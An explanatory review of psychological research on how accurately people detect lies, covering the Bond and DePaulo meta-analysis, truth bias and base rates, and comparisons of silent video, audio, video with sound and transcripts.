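# Human lie detection from behaviour and from words: what the meta-analyses found

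## How do researchers measure whether people can spot a lie?

Psychologists have mostly studied lie detection as the task of deciding from someone's words and manner whether that person is lying. Most people think this is done by watching the speaker. When the psychologist Charles Bond and an international team asked people in dozens of countries how they can tell that someone is lying, 63.7% said that liars avert their gaze. Fewer than 1% mentioned a motive to lie or a later confession, according to *Deception detection research*, an essay on what such findings mean for the philosophy of testimony.

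A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies statistically. In the largest meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments, judges who could only see the speaker did about as well as a coin toss. Judges who heard the speaker or just read a transcript did only slightly better.

For their meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) gathered every English-language report they could find up to September 2005. They ended with 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. The meta-analysis remains the usual benchmark for human performance. For example, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) compares language models against it.

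### The standard experiment

Researchers have speakers (called "senders" in many papers) make some true statements and some false ones, and usually record them. Because the researchers set up the lies, they know which statements are false. Other people, the judges (or "receivers"), then watch, hear or read the statements and decide whether each speaker was lying.

In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges assessed one 52-second statement from each of 16 speakers. Most judges were college students. They did not know the speakers and had to decide immediately. Only about 12% of the groups of judges had an incentive to get the answer right, while about 40% judged speakers who had some added motive to be believed. In 343 of the 384 groups, exactly half the statements were lies.

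Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, use data from an experiment in which fifty people each answered eight short questions about everyday matters, such as a favourite holiday destination or their parents' occupation. They were asked to answer four truthfully and lie on the other four. The same fifty people then judged one another's answers, producing 19,348 usable judgements, nearly twice as many as in the biggest study in the 2006 collection. The judges were right 55% of the time.

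Bond and DePaulo included only studies of unaided judgement. They excluded studies in which judges received training, were told where to direct their attention, or already knew the speakers. They also excluded experiments that gave judges a polygraph record, a formal scheme for scoring statements, or codings of behaviour from repeated viewings. Their result therefore describes how well people detect lies after a brief encounter with a stranger. It provides little evidence about what a judge could learn with more time, knowledge of the speaker's motives, or physical evidence. Bond and DePaulo consider the absence of such information a real limit of this literature.

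The cues available to a judge depend on the channel, which can be silent video, audio, video with sound, or a written transcript. A cue is any feature of behaviour, voice or words that might differ between lies and truths. Silent video carries only visible behaviour, meaning the face, gaze, hands and posture. Audio carries the voice, meaning how someone speaks (pitch, pauses, speed), and the verbal content, meaning the words and what they state, such as details, contradictions and claims that someone could check. A transcript carries only the verbal content. Researchers still build experiments around these distinctions. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, presented 246 participants with true and false autobiographical statements as audio, a transcript or video with sound, and collected both credibility ratings and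 true-or-lie verdicts.

The claim that people cannot detect lies from behaviour usually covers speech too, though readers may well picture only faces and hands. Bond and DePaulo set out to measure how well people detect deceit "from behavior", but about two thirds of their groups of judges had video with sound and could hear every word. They use "extra-behavioral information" to mean things like motives or a speaker's general propensity to lie.

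### The overall result

Researchers measure accuracy by averaging the percentage of truths that judges call true and the percentage of lies that they call lies. Guessing gives 50%. Across the 292 groups of judges who gave true-or-lie verdicts, Bond and DePaulo found a mean accuracy of 53.98%. In the 207 groups for which they could calculate the two percentages separately, judges recognised 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies, which the paper's abstract shortens to 61% and 47%.

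Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven groups passed 60%, and the extreme scores came from small studies. The more judgements a group's score was based on, the closer it tended to be to the average. The study with the most judgements (10,304) had an accuracy of 54.30%. Selective publication does not seem to have inflated the average, since unpublished studies gave slightly higher accuracy than published ones (53.75% against 53.19%, a difference well within chance).

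Levine, Daiku and Masip add a reason to be wary of surprising results from small experiments. Speakers differ in how easy they are to judge, and this spread is roughly seven times as large as the spread in skill between judges. A result based on only a handful of speakers may therefore reflect the peculiarities of those speakers.

### Experts, and two ways of comparing

The 2006 collection includes 2,842 experts, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors, who might be expected to spot lies better than students. Whether they do depends on how researchers compare the two groups.

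One way to compare experts with lay people is to set the expert groups beside the lay groups from all the other studies. Experts then average 54.51% accuracy and lay people 53.31%, a statistically significant difference. But the two sets of people mostly judged different speakers, telling different lies under different conditions, and any of these differences could produce the gap. Another way is to use only studies in which experts and lay people judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo found 19 such studies, which yielded 20 comparisons, and in these the experts had no lead. The effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, was −0.025 (95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055), slightly in favour of the lay people but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

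Comparisons across studies also suggest that onlookers are better at catching lies than the person the speaker is talking to (54.06% against 52.27%), but experiments that varied this directly found no significant difference. Comparisons within an experiment deserve more weight than comparisons between experiments because they can hold the statements constant, even though there are usually far fewer of them to pool.

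### Why the ability looks tiny in percentages and moderate as d

Bond and DePaulo report that people distinguish lies from truths with an effect size (d) of about 0.40. This is larger than about 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of social psychology research, although accuracy four percentage points above chance looks very small.

Both figures describe the same performance. To get d, researchers subtract the percentage of lies that judges call true from the percentage of truths that they call true, then divide by a standard deviation, ideally the one that describes how much judges differ from one another. When judges give ratings, researchers use average honesty ratings instead of percentages. At the pooled rates, judges call 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies true, a gap of about 9 points. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 22 points, d is roughly 0.40.

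So d compares the gap with the differences between judges, and judges do not differ much. Levine, Daiku and Masip argue that this is why 54% is reliably better than 50%, since nearly everyone is slightly better than chance and hardly anyone is much better. In their fifty-person data set, the standard deviation of judges' accuracy was only 3 percentage points. A longer test can also produce a larger d without any gain in skill, because lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many statements, making each judge's score steadier. The percentage is more useful than d for estimating how often a judge will be right.

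A third measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence. Suppose that every statement leaves the judge with some impression of honesty. The impressions from truths form one bell curve, and those from lies form another centred a little lower. The judge draws a line and calls everything above it true. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in the curves' standard deviations. Moving the line changes how many statements the judge believes without changing d′.

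Bond and DePaulo obtained a mean d′ of 0.24, which implies that the curves for lies and truths overlap heavily. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge does best by drawing the line midway between the curves, 0.12 standard deviations from each centre. About 54.8% of each curve falls on the correct side of that line, so 54.8% is the highest accuracy possible on this model. Judges in the relevant studies averaged 54.45%, so they lost only about a third of a percentage point by drawing the line in the wrong place. The rest of their errors came from the overlap. Even if a judge could compare one truth and one lie side by side, a d′ of 0.24 means that the truth would seem more honest only about 57 times in 100.

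### Truth bias and the base rate

Across 207 groups, judges called about 57% of statements true, although in most studies only half were. This tendency to judge more statements true than false, regardless of whether they are true, is called truth bias. Because of it, judges are more accurate on truths than on lies, a gap that the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the veracity effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*.

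This kind of bias is separate from skill. In the 2006 data, how often a group of judges said "true" had almost no correlation with the group's accuracy (−0.008). Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. The pattern seems to hold for individuals too. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites replication work in which people who generally trust others believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

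Truth bias has a practical consequence once lies and truths are not equally common. The share of statements in a setting that are lies is the base rate. Levine and the communication researcher Hee Sun Park proposed a simple formula for the share of all judgements that will be correct:

correct judgements = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

The middle column below shows the formula's results for the pooled rates of 61.34% and 47.55%. The right-hand column shows the score of someone who believes every statement.

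| Base rate of lies | Correct judgements at the pooled rates | Correct judgements if one believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 95% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 75% | 51% | 25% |
| 95% | 48% | 5% |

The judge's ability is the same in every row, and only the mix of true and false statements changes. That mix also determines how likely a statement the judge flags as a lie is to be one. Bond and DePaulo similarly estimated accuracy at roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. They warned that the calculation assumes judges are no more suspicious where lying is common. Judges probably are more suspicious there, and liars who can choose will prefer to lie where people are trusting.

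An unequal mix of truths and lies can mislead researchers too. Markowitz and Levine gave four language models the core principles of seven theories of deception, one theory at a time, and had them judge 700 statements, of which 416 were true. Under one theory, which favours belief, the models called 88.1% of the statements true and were right 57.9% of the time. Under another, which involves looking for details that someone could check, they called only 32.2% true and were right 55.2% of the time. The first theory had an advantage because most of the statements were true. Averaging accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies removes that advantage and reverses the order, with the first theory at 50.8%, barely above chance, and the second at 58.9%.

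### Truth-default theory

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine presents truth-default theory as an alternative to the search for cues. According to the theory, people ordinarily believe what others tell them, and doubt usually does not occur to them until something triggers suspicion. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples of such triggers.

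The idea goes back to an experiment from Levine's time as a graduate student, in which judges still believed more often than not, even after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. Levine at first thought truth bias was lazy thinking and the immediate cause of poor lie detection. The d′ calculation above is evidence against its being the immediate cause, at least where half the statements are lies, because a perfectly neutral judge would hardly do better. Levine now considers the default useful, arguing that communication could not function without it and that most people are honest most of the time. The top row of the table is consistent with this, since believing everything beats case-by-case judgement by 34 points when 5% of statements are lies. However, counting correct judgements treats all errors as equally serious, although believing one lie can do more harm than doubting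 many true statements.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) reanalyzes the 2006 data from the standpoint of truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of making half the statements lies, as nearly all the experiments did. The even split prevents a judge who always answers "true" from appearing skilled, but it also sets the base rate of lies well above what the theory assumes for everyday talk. Outside the laboratory, the separate accuracy rates for truths and lies are therefore a better starting point than the 54% average, though even they hold only if judges are about as trusting there as they were in the experiments.

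Bond and DePaulo had explained truth bias differently. They argued that people picture a liar as anxious and guilt-ridden, rarely meet anyone who fits that picture, and hesitate to call a statement a lie because that would brand the speaker a liar. Researchers cannot use the pooled averages to choose between the two accounts, because both predict that judges will believe too many lies. Both also suggest that the bias is stronger outside the laboratory, because experiments make people consider whether someone is lying, which they seldom do in ordinary conversation.

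## Do people judge lies better by watching, listening or reading?

The 54% average comes mostly from judges who could both see and hear the speaker, so it does not show what sight and sound each contribute. Bond and DePaulo therefore also compared accuracy across media. Judges were least accurate with silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between audio, transcripts and video with sound.

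### Comparisons within experiments

The firmest evidence comes from 50 studies in which the researchers themselves varied the channel, for example by showing one group of judges a set of interviews with the sound off and playing another group only the soundtrack. Bond and DePaulo extracted 177 comparisons between channels from these studies. Judges gave true-or-lie verdicts in 98 of the comparisons and rated honesty on a scale in the other 79. To pool the two kinds, Bond and DePaulo converted each comparison to an effect size, d. In the table, a negative d means that judges did worse with the channel named first.

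| Channels compared | Number of comparisons | d |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video against video with sound | 58 | −0.44 |
| Silent video against audio | 34 | −0.37 |
| Silent video against transcript | 10 | −0.28 |
| Audio against video with sound | 47 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The first three differences are much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The fourth is close to zero and fairly precise (95% confidence interval −0.113 to 0.001). If adding the picture to the soundtrack helps at all, the average benefit is probably no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

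These rows account for 149 of the 177 comparisons. The other 28 presumably compared transcripts with audio or with video that had sound. Bond and DePaulo report no significant difference there either, but they give no effect sizes, so readers or listeners could still have a modest advantage.

These effects are small in percentage terms. When each judge assesses twenty statements, accuracy scores typically have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so an effect of −0.44 means accuracy is about 4 points lower.

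### Extra correct judgements per thousand

Bond and DePaulo also averaged accuracy by channel across the whole collection, including the many studies that used only one channel. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video (37 groups), 53.0% with audio (36 groups) and 54.0% with video and sound (212 groups). The paper gives no such average for transcripts.

If judges assessed 1,000 statements, half of them lies, tossing a coin would get about 500 right. At the rates above, they would get 505 right with silent video, 530 with audio and 540 with video and sound.

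The studies behind these averages differ in ways besides the channel, so Bond and DePaulo adjusted the figures for the speakers' motivation and preparation, the judges' expertise and several other features. The adjusted accuracies are 50.4% for silent video, 53.8% for audio and 54.0% for video with sound. Compared with silent video, judges get 34 more judgements right per thousand with audio and 36 more with video with sound. The adjustment removes most of the apparent advantage of video with sound over audio alone, which fits the near-zero difference in the experiments.

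Sound also makes judges more trusting. They called 52.2% of statements true on silent video, 58.8% on audio and 56.3% on video with sound. When half the statements are lies, these shares and the accuracy figures together determine how many truths and how many lies judges classified correctly:

truths recognised = accuracy + share judged true − 50%

lies caught = accuracy − share judged true + 50%

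| Channel | Accuracy | Statements judged true | Truths recognised | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% | about 53% | about 48% |
| Audio | 53.0% | 58.8% | about 62% | about 44% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% | about 60% | about 48% |

The last two columns are rough, because the accuracy figures and the shares judged true come partly from different sets of studies, but they suggest that sound helps judges recognise truths, by roughly 8 or 9 points, without helping them catch lies. In signal-detection terms, sound helps judges tell truths from lies slightly better, and it also makes them believe more statements. Both changes help them recognise truths, but the second roughly cancels the benefit of the first for catching lies. A judge who gained the sound without becoming more trusting should catch somewhat more lies.

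In experiments that varied the channel, people judged speakers less truthful on silent video than on video with sound (d = −0.29, 14 comparisons) or on audio (d = −0.34, 15 comparisons). They also judged speakers less truthful from transcripts than from video with sound (d = −0.32), but only five comparisons support this. Speakers seem to look less honest than they sound, and Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a largely visual stereotype of liars as nervous.

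### What the comparison leaves open

Sound gives a judge both the words and the voice, so the advantage of audio over silent video cannot show which of the two matters. Only the transcript comparisons separate them, and just ten of those compare transcripts with silent video. The audio effect (0.37) is 0.09 larger than the transcript effect (0.28), but this difference could easily be noise rather than a benefit of hearing the voice, because the two effects come from different sets of comparisons, with different speakers and lies. A direct test of the voice would need recordings in which judges can hear the speaker but cannot make out the words.

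The transcripts are also records of speech, so the advantage of reading over silent viewing may not carry over to messages that were originally written. Someone writing an email can revise it before anyone reads it, and may lie differently from someone answering an interviewer aloud.

The pooled effects may also be less precise than reported. The 177 comparisons came from 50 studies, and comparisons from the same study often share speakers or judges. Bond and DePaulo seem to have treated them as independent, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow. The gap between silent video and video with sound is many times its margin of error, so this problem matters little there. It matters more for the comparison between audio alone and video with sound, whose interval only just includes zero.

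"Silent video" covers several things too, since some studies showed only the face and others only the body.

### The much higher estimate from 1981

A 1981 review by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal put people's ability to detect lies much higher than Bond and DePaulo did. For judges with access to speech, the review gave an average d of 1.14, while Bond and DePaulo found 0.42 for audio and 0.44 for video with sound. They point out that a d of 1.14 would exceed about 95% of the effects in the compilation of social psychology research they used for comparison.

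Part of the difference is probably statistical. Kalbfleisch's doctoral dissertation, *Accuracy in Deception Detection* (1985), argued that the 1981 review had used the wrong formula for most of its studies. The review calculated d from F, a commonly reported test statistic, with a formula designed for experiments that compare two separate groups of people. But in most lie-detection experiments, the same judge assesses both truths and lies.

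Suppose judges give truths an average honesty rating of 5.5 and lies an average of 5.0, and the standard deviation among judges is 1 point for each. The effect size is then 0.5 divided by 1, or 0.5. But judges who rate truths generously tend to rate lies generously too, so the gap between the two ratings varies less from judge to judge than the ratings do. If the standard deviation of the gap is only half a point, dividing by that gives an effect size of 1.0. When every judge sees both truths and lies, the study's F statistic reflects this smaller spread, so putting it into a formula for separate groups makes judges look better at detecting lies than they are.

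Bond and DePaulo avoided the problem where they could. To get their standard deviation, they averaged the variance among judges in ratings of truths and in ratings of lies, then took the square root. When a paper did not report enough for this, they sometimes used the standard deviation of the gap, so their estimate may still be a little high. They also had far more evidence than the early reviewers. In 107 groups of judges who rated honesty on a scale, the kind of data behind the high early estimates, the average d was 0.35. It is unclear how much of the fall from 1.14 comes from the formula and how much from the additional studies.

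Kalbfleisch instead pooled percentages, which need no standard deviation. The dissertation covers 32 studies with 3,439 judges, all of whom assessed equal numbers of truths and lies. Average accuracy was 51% for silent video, 57% for video with sound, 58% for audio and 61% for transcripts. Silent video already came last in 1985, though the other channels scored higher than they later would in the larger collection.

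One experiment accounts for much of the transcripts' lead. In 1968 Maier and Thurber compared people who watched and heard a role-played interview with people who only heard it or only read the transcript. The watchers were right 58% of the time, and the listeners and readers 77%. If Kalbfleisch weighted this experiment by its 219 judges, leaving it out lowers the transcript average from 61% to about 57% and the audio average from 58% to about 55%, while video with sound stays at 57%. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which speakers played an imagined person in an imagined situation, which may well have ruled out this one.

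Other early work found no such advantage for readers. Bauchner (1976), in *Detecting Deception*, had 80 observers watch speakers live through a one-way mirror, see them on videotape, hear them on audiotape or read a transcript. Trained coders estimated how much information each channel gave. The amount of information had no significant relationship with accuracy. But with 80 observers split across four conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

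### Later experiments that included silent video

Since 2006 several teams have repeated the comparison with new kinds of lies. George, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Media and Culture on Deception Detection Accuracy*, used interviews with students in the United States, Spain and India who had embellished a scholarship application. The researchers treated anything on the application but not on the student's résumé as false. From each country's interviews they made 32 segments, half honest and half dishonest, and divided them equally among text, audio, silent video and video with sound.

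In a post for the LSE Business Review blog, George reports that judges did worst with silent video and about equally well with the other three channels. This matches the pattern in the 2006 meta-analysis, but with new speakers from three countries. According to the post, judges could also detect deception when they did not understand the speaker's language. If so, the voice or visible behaviour must carry some information. The judges most often gave tone or pitch of voice, fidgeting and vague answers as their reasons for suspicion.

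Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014) found a different result in *Video killed the radio star?*. To study lies with serious consequences, they collected 20 televised appeals by people with a missing relative. Ten speakers were sincere, and overwhelming evidence showed that the other ten had killed the person they were appealing for. The clips averaged 17 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned 231 Canadian undergraduates to video with sound, silent video, audio or a transcript, and every student judged all 20 appeals.

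Average accuracy was 54.1% for transcripts, 52.8% for audio, 52.0% for silent video and 51.2% for video with sound, and the differences were not significant. But with about 58 judges per channel, the margin of error on a difference between two channels is roughly 3.6 points either way, which is about the size of the gap between silent video and video with sound in the 2006 averages. Evanoff and colleagues put the statistical power of their test at 0.25, or about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a channel difference, though it doesn't support the idea that high stakes make liars easy to see.

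Judges' trust did vary by channel. Readers judged 11.8 of the 20 appeals honest, against about 10 in every other group. As a result, they recognised 63% of the sincere appeals but only 45% of the deceptive ones, while listeners got 53% of each right. The readers' greater trust contradicts the 2006 result, in which judges trusted transcripts less than video with sound. That result rests on only five comparisons, so it is hard to predict whether reading will make a judge more or less trusting.

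Evanoff and colleagues also asked how the appeals made people feel, to see whether emotional reactions separated truths from lies better than verdicts did. Averaged over all the channels, they did not. Only the readers reported more sadness, sympathy and fear after sincere appeals, and the differences were small (sympathy averaged 3.97 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale). The researchers also state that people who saw and heard the appeals felt more sympathy for the sincere speakers, but the averages they report for that group are 3.66 for sincere appeals and 3.69 for deceptive ones. They tested seven emotions in four channels, so some differences could have appeared by chance, and the readers' reactions are at best worth testing again.

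Sound made a much larger difference in an experiment where nobody told the speakers to lie. In Sweeney and Ceci (2014), *Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex*, a supposed trainee interviewed each speaker, let them know how much the job mattered, and deliberately made three mistakes in recording their answers. A supervisor then came in, explained that the trainee could have the job only with two mistakes or fewer, and asked the speaker whether the trainee had met that limit. Some speakers lied to protect the trainee. The researchers chose 24 clips of older adults and college students, half lies and half truths. Each of 161 judges received a third of the clips as silent video, a third as audio and a third as video with sound.

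Judges were right 54% of the time with silent video, 64% with audio alone and 68% with video and sound. They did better with either audio alone or video and sound than with silent video, but the difference between the two conditions with sound was not significant. Students gained the most from sound, scoring 54% with silent video, 68% with audio alone and 75% with video and sound. Older judges scored 53% with silent video and 61% in both conditions with sound. Judges were biased towards believing the speaker in every condition, and far more so when they could hear the speaker, which again agrees with the meta-analysis.

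These scores are unusually high. Sweeney and Ceci suggest that people who choose to lie feel more anxiety or guilt than people told to lie, and show it. Another possible explanation is the number of mistakes the speakers reported. Liars had to report fewer than three, while truth-tellers reported three unless they had miscounted or forgotten some. If the clips included that answer, a judge could reason that hardly anyone would invent mistakes that might cost the trainee the job, so a report of three was probably true. Few everyday lies can be detected that way, so the advantage may not be as large in other settings. With only 24 speakers, individual quirks may also have affected the results.

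Judges may sense that they can learn little from silent video. In an early experiment, *Detecting Deceptive Communication*, judges who had only silent video were less confident than those who had audio or a transcript. Confidence is usually a poor guide to accuracy, although in Sweeney and Ceci's experiment the more confident judges tended to be right more often.

### Later experiments without silent video

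Much of the recent research examines whether seeing a speaker interferes with listening. In a conference paper, *Heuristics and modalities in determining truth versus deception*, and a 2008 article, Burgoon, Blair and Strom studied how the channel affects judges' biases. For the article, they had judges assess interviews about a mock theft as video with sound, audio alone or a transcript. Evanoff and colleagues note that judges did best with audio. Bogaard and colleagues add that seeing the speaker made judges more likely both to doubt truths and to believe lies.

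Partly because of results like this, Bogaard and colleagues expected judges who watched video with sound to do worst in their experiment, published in January 2026. They registered that prediction before collecting data. Their 14 speakers each described a real bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, and one they had made up. The accounts lasted about a minute and a half. Each of the 246 judges received eight accounts, four true and four false, all in the same channel.

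Averaging the published rates for truths and lies gives an accuracy of 50.0% for audio, 49.1% for transcripts and 47.4% for video with sound. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the channels, and nor did the credibility ratings, which were about 6 out of 10 for both truths and lies.

| Source | Silent video | Audio | Video with sound | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalbfleisch, pooled | 51% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
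| Bond and DePaulo, pooled | 50.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% | not reported |
| Evanoff and colleagues | 52.0% | 52.8% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Sweeney and Ceci | 54% | 64% | 68% | not tested |
| Bogaard and colleagues | not tested | 50.0% | 47.4% | 49.1% |

The new result agrees with the meta-analysis. Bond and DePaulo found a difference only between silent video and the other channels, and Bogaard and colleagues did not test silent video. The three channels that Bogaard and colleagues compared all include the words, and Bond and DePaulo had found no significant difference among those three either.

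The experiment is less informative about small differences between channels. Each channel received about 656 judgements, so the difference between two channels has a margin of error of around 5 points, even before accounting for differences between speakers. Judges also could not tell these truths from these lies in any channel. If the accounts contained few useful clues, changing the channel was unlikely to help or harm judges. The experiment does count against the view that seeing a speaker seriously distracts people, at least for short accounts like these.

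Other comparisons of video with sound, audio alone and text give conflicting results about which is best. George and Luo (2019), in *The Effects of Media Differences and Expertise on Deception Detection Accuracy*, found that human-resources experts and students both did better with video and sound than with audio alone. The thesis *Deception and communication media* reports the reverse. George and Robb (2021), in *Comparing Australians’ and Americans’ Abilities to Detect Deception across Cultures*, found that people did better with video and sound than with text. Evanoff and colleagues cite an experiment on statements by criminal suspects in which people did best with audio and worst with transcripts, and Bogaard and colleagues cite one on confessions in which people did worst with video and sound.

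If the average difference is close to zero and each experiment uses few speakers, results should scatter in both directions. Some of the scatter could also reflect real effects, since seeing the speaker might help judges with one kind of lie and hurt them with another. Comparing the experiments cannot establish this, because they differ in speakers, lies, judges and length of statement all at once. The pooled result is the better guide until someone varies the kind of lie and the channel together, with many speakers.

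### What judges believe about words

People who can read or hear a speaker's words may still not know which verbal cues to look for. Before the judging began, Bogaard and colleagues asked their participants about 17 such cues, including the amount of detail, the coherence of the story and whether speakers correct themselves. For each cue, participants said whether liars show it more than truth-tellers, less or equally often, or that they did not know. The researchers then compared these answers with earlier research, which by their reading supports ten of the 17 cues as signs of truth or deception.

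The average participant got 5.5 of the 17 right. As a group, they recognised only two of the ten useful cues, that liars' accounts tend to be less coherent and that they tend to contain more inconsistencies. On inconsistencies, 76% gave the right answer. Almost 60% thought that spontaneous corrections are more common in lies, and 51% thought the same of accounts told out of order, though earlier studies link both to truthful accounts. 35% expected less detail from liars, and 37% expected more.

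Participants with more correct beliefs rated truthful accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.136), but their beliefs were unrelated to their ratings of lies (0.009). For true-or-lie verdicts, the correlation between correct beliefs and accuracy was 0.119 on truths, just short of significance, and −0.029 on lies. An earlier experiment by Bogaard and Meijer found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.19 for ratings of truths and none for lies. Even that correlation would account for less than 4% of the variation in judges' ratings of truths.

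Bogaard and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of the useful verbal cues are signs of truthfulness. People who know these cues can recognise a convincing true account, but they can't identify a lie just because the cues are missing, since liars' accounts vary a great deal. The questionnaire may also have drawn participants' attention to the cues just before they started judging, but their accuracy was still not above chance in any channel.

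## What evidence supports watching a speaker's behaviour?

People have firmer beliefs about how liars behave than about what liars say. Charles Bond's team had researchers in 58 countries each ask 20 men and 20 women how they can tell when people are lying. Vrij and Fisher (2020) report in *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* that the answers contained 103 different beliefs. Looking away was the most common answer in 51 of the countries, and 64% of all participants gave it. Nervousness (28%), incoherent speech (25%) and body movements (25%) came next. Of 99 British police officers asked a similar question, 73% mentioned gaze.

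Despite this wide agreement, a meta-analysis that Vrij and Fisher cite found that liars and truth-tellers have similar patterns of gaze. Researchers who defend the value of watching behaviour accept this. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the psychologist David Matsumoto calls the idea that liars avoid eye contact more myth than reality. The scientific case for watching behaviour rests on other signs, which most people do not think to look for.

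### Leakage theory

The best-known case for watching a speaker's behaviour comes from Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*. They argued that liars have to control what their bodies show, and control some parts much better than others. When control fails, an observer may see leakage, which reveals what the speaker is hiding, or a deception clue, which reveals only that the speaker is hiding something. A flash of fear on the face of someone pretending to be calm is leakage, while constant shifting of the legs is a deception clue.

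According to the theory, people have the best control over the parts of the body that others watch. The face moves quickly, can form many distinct expressions and is nearly always visible. Others look at it, comment on it and hold people responsible for what it shows, so everyone practises managing their expressions. Legs and feet move slowly, can express little and are often under a table. Others rarely comment on them, and people barely notice their own. Hands fall in between. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected liars to put on false expressions, to do little more with their hands than keep them still, and to neglect their feet. Someone might, for example, smile pleasantly while tearing at a fingernail.

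Ekman and Friesen made one exception. The face reacts so fast that a real emotion may appear on it before the speaker can suppress it. They wrote that the face is equipped to "lie the most and leak the most", but they thought that untrained observers usually miss these expressions, later called microexpressions.

Detecting lies from behaviour assumes that lying changes how a person feels or thinks, and that the change affects how the person looks or sounds. A chapter published by the US National Academies calls this the key assumption. Ekman and Friesen applied it only to situations in which at least one person has something important at stake, and set aside white lies and games.

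### Is the body more revealing than the face?

The 1981 review by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal supported the theory. It pooled four studies that compared the face with the body and found that the body revealed more. *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception* (Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues, 1982) reports the result as z = 4.48, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. But z grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it does not measure how much more the body revealed.

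Bond and DePaulo had more data and found that judges could barely tell lies from truths when watching silent video. They sorted the silent-video studies by what the judges could see. In the table, a d of zero means that judges could not tell lies from truths. With audio, d was 0.42.

| What judges could see | Groups of judges | d |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 15 | 0.01 |
| Body only | 9 | −0.15 |
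| Face and body | 29 | 0.12 |

The result for the face fits the theory, which says that people control their faces well. The result for the body does not, since judges who saw only the body found lies, if anything, slightly more honest than truths. However, there were only nine such groups of judges, and they watched different speakers from the groups who saw only faces. The 1981 review probably made the fairer comparison, since it used studies that looked at both the face and the body, but it had only four of them. Bond and DePaulo conclude that researchers have tested the idea about the body too rarely to know whether it is right. Even if it is right, the body could reveal more than the face while still revealing less than a transcript.

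There is better evidence that the voice reveals something. Zuckerman and colleagues asked 60 students to describe people they liked, disliked, dominated or submitted to. Each student described each person three times, once truthfully, once hiding the feeling and once pretending to feel the opposite. The researchers filtered the recordings so that listeners could hear the tone of voice but not make out the words. Nine judges classified each description as truthful, concealing or deceptive, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 41% of the time when they heard the filtered voice and 38% of the time when they saw the face without sound. Only the score for the voice was clearly above chance.

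The voice had its largest advantage when students described people they dominated (42% against 36%), and almost none when they described people they disliked (40% against 39%). So the way people speak can reveal a little about a lie even when listeners can't understand the words, at least when the lie is about feelings. This supports listening to how people speak more than watching them.

### Does trying hard make a liar easier to catch?

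The motivational impairment hypothesis is the main reason to expect that behaviour might sometimes be more useful than a transcript. DePaulo, Lanier and Davis proposed it in 1983, after Ekman and Friesen's theory had become influential. Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the Motivation Impairment Effect during Deceptive and Truthful Interaction*, quote the original prediction that judges with access to nonverbal cues should catch highly motivated liars more often than unmotivated ones, while judges who have only the words should catch motivated liars less often.

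The reasoning is that liars who try harder can tell a more plausible story, but the effort also makes them tense, and trying to hide the tension makes their manner less convincing. A worried liar might therefore be easier to catch on video than on paper.

Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, which gave 42 comparisons. Judges told lies from truths slightly better when the speakers were motivated (d = 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.22). On a test of twenty statements, this amounts to fewer than 2 extra correct judgements per hundred. Across the whole collection of studies, accuracy was about the same for unmotivated speakers (53.4%) and motivated ones (53.9%). The comparisons within experiments deserve more weight than these overall averages, so there may well be a real effect, but it is small.

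DePaulo, Lanier and Davis predicted that motivation would have opposite effects on lie detection from nonverbal cues and from words alone. The pooled figure also leaves this prediction untested, because Bond and DePaulo do not report the effect of motivation separately for transcripts. A small average gain does not show that a motivated liar is easier to catch by watching than by reading.

Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. On silent video, judges called 54.4% of statements by unmotivated speakers true, but only 46.8% of statements by motivated speakers. Bond and DePaulo argue that people who fear they won't be believed look like the stereotype of a nervous liar, whether or not they are lying. When judges heard only audio, motivation made no significant difference to how truthful speakers seemed.

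This effect could easily be mistaken for better lie detection. If judges were right 50.5% of the time on silent video, whether or not the speakers were motivated, the shares judged true above would mean that they caught about 46% of unmotivated speakers' lies and 54% of motivated speakers' lies. But the share of truths they recognised would fall from 55% to 47%. Someone who counted only the lies would conclude that motivation makes lies easier to detect, when the judges were only more suspicious of motivated speakers.

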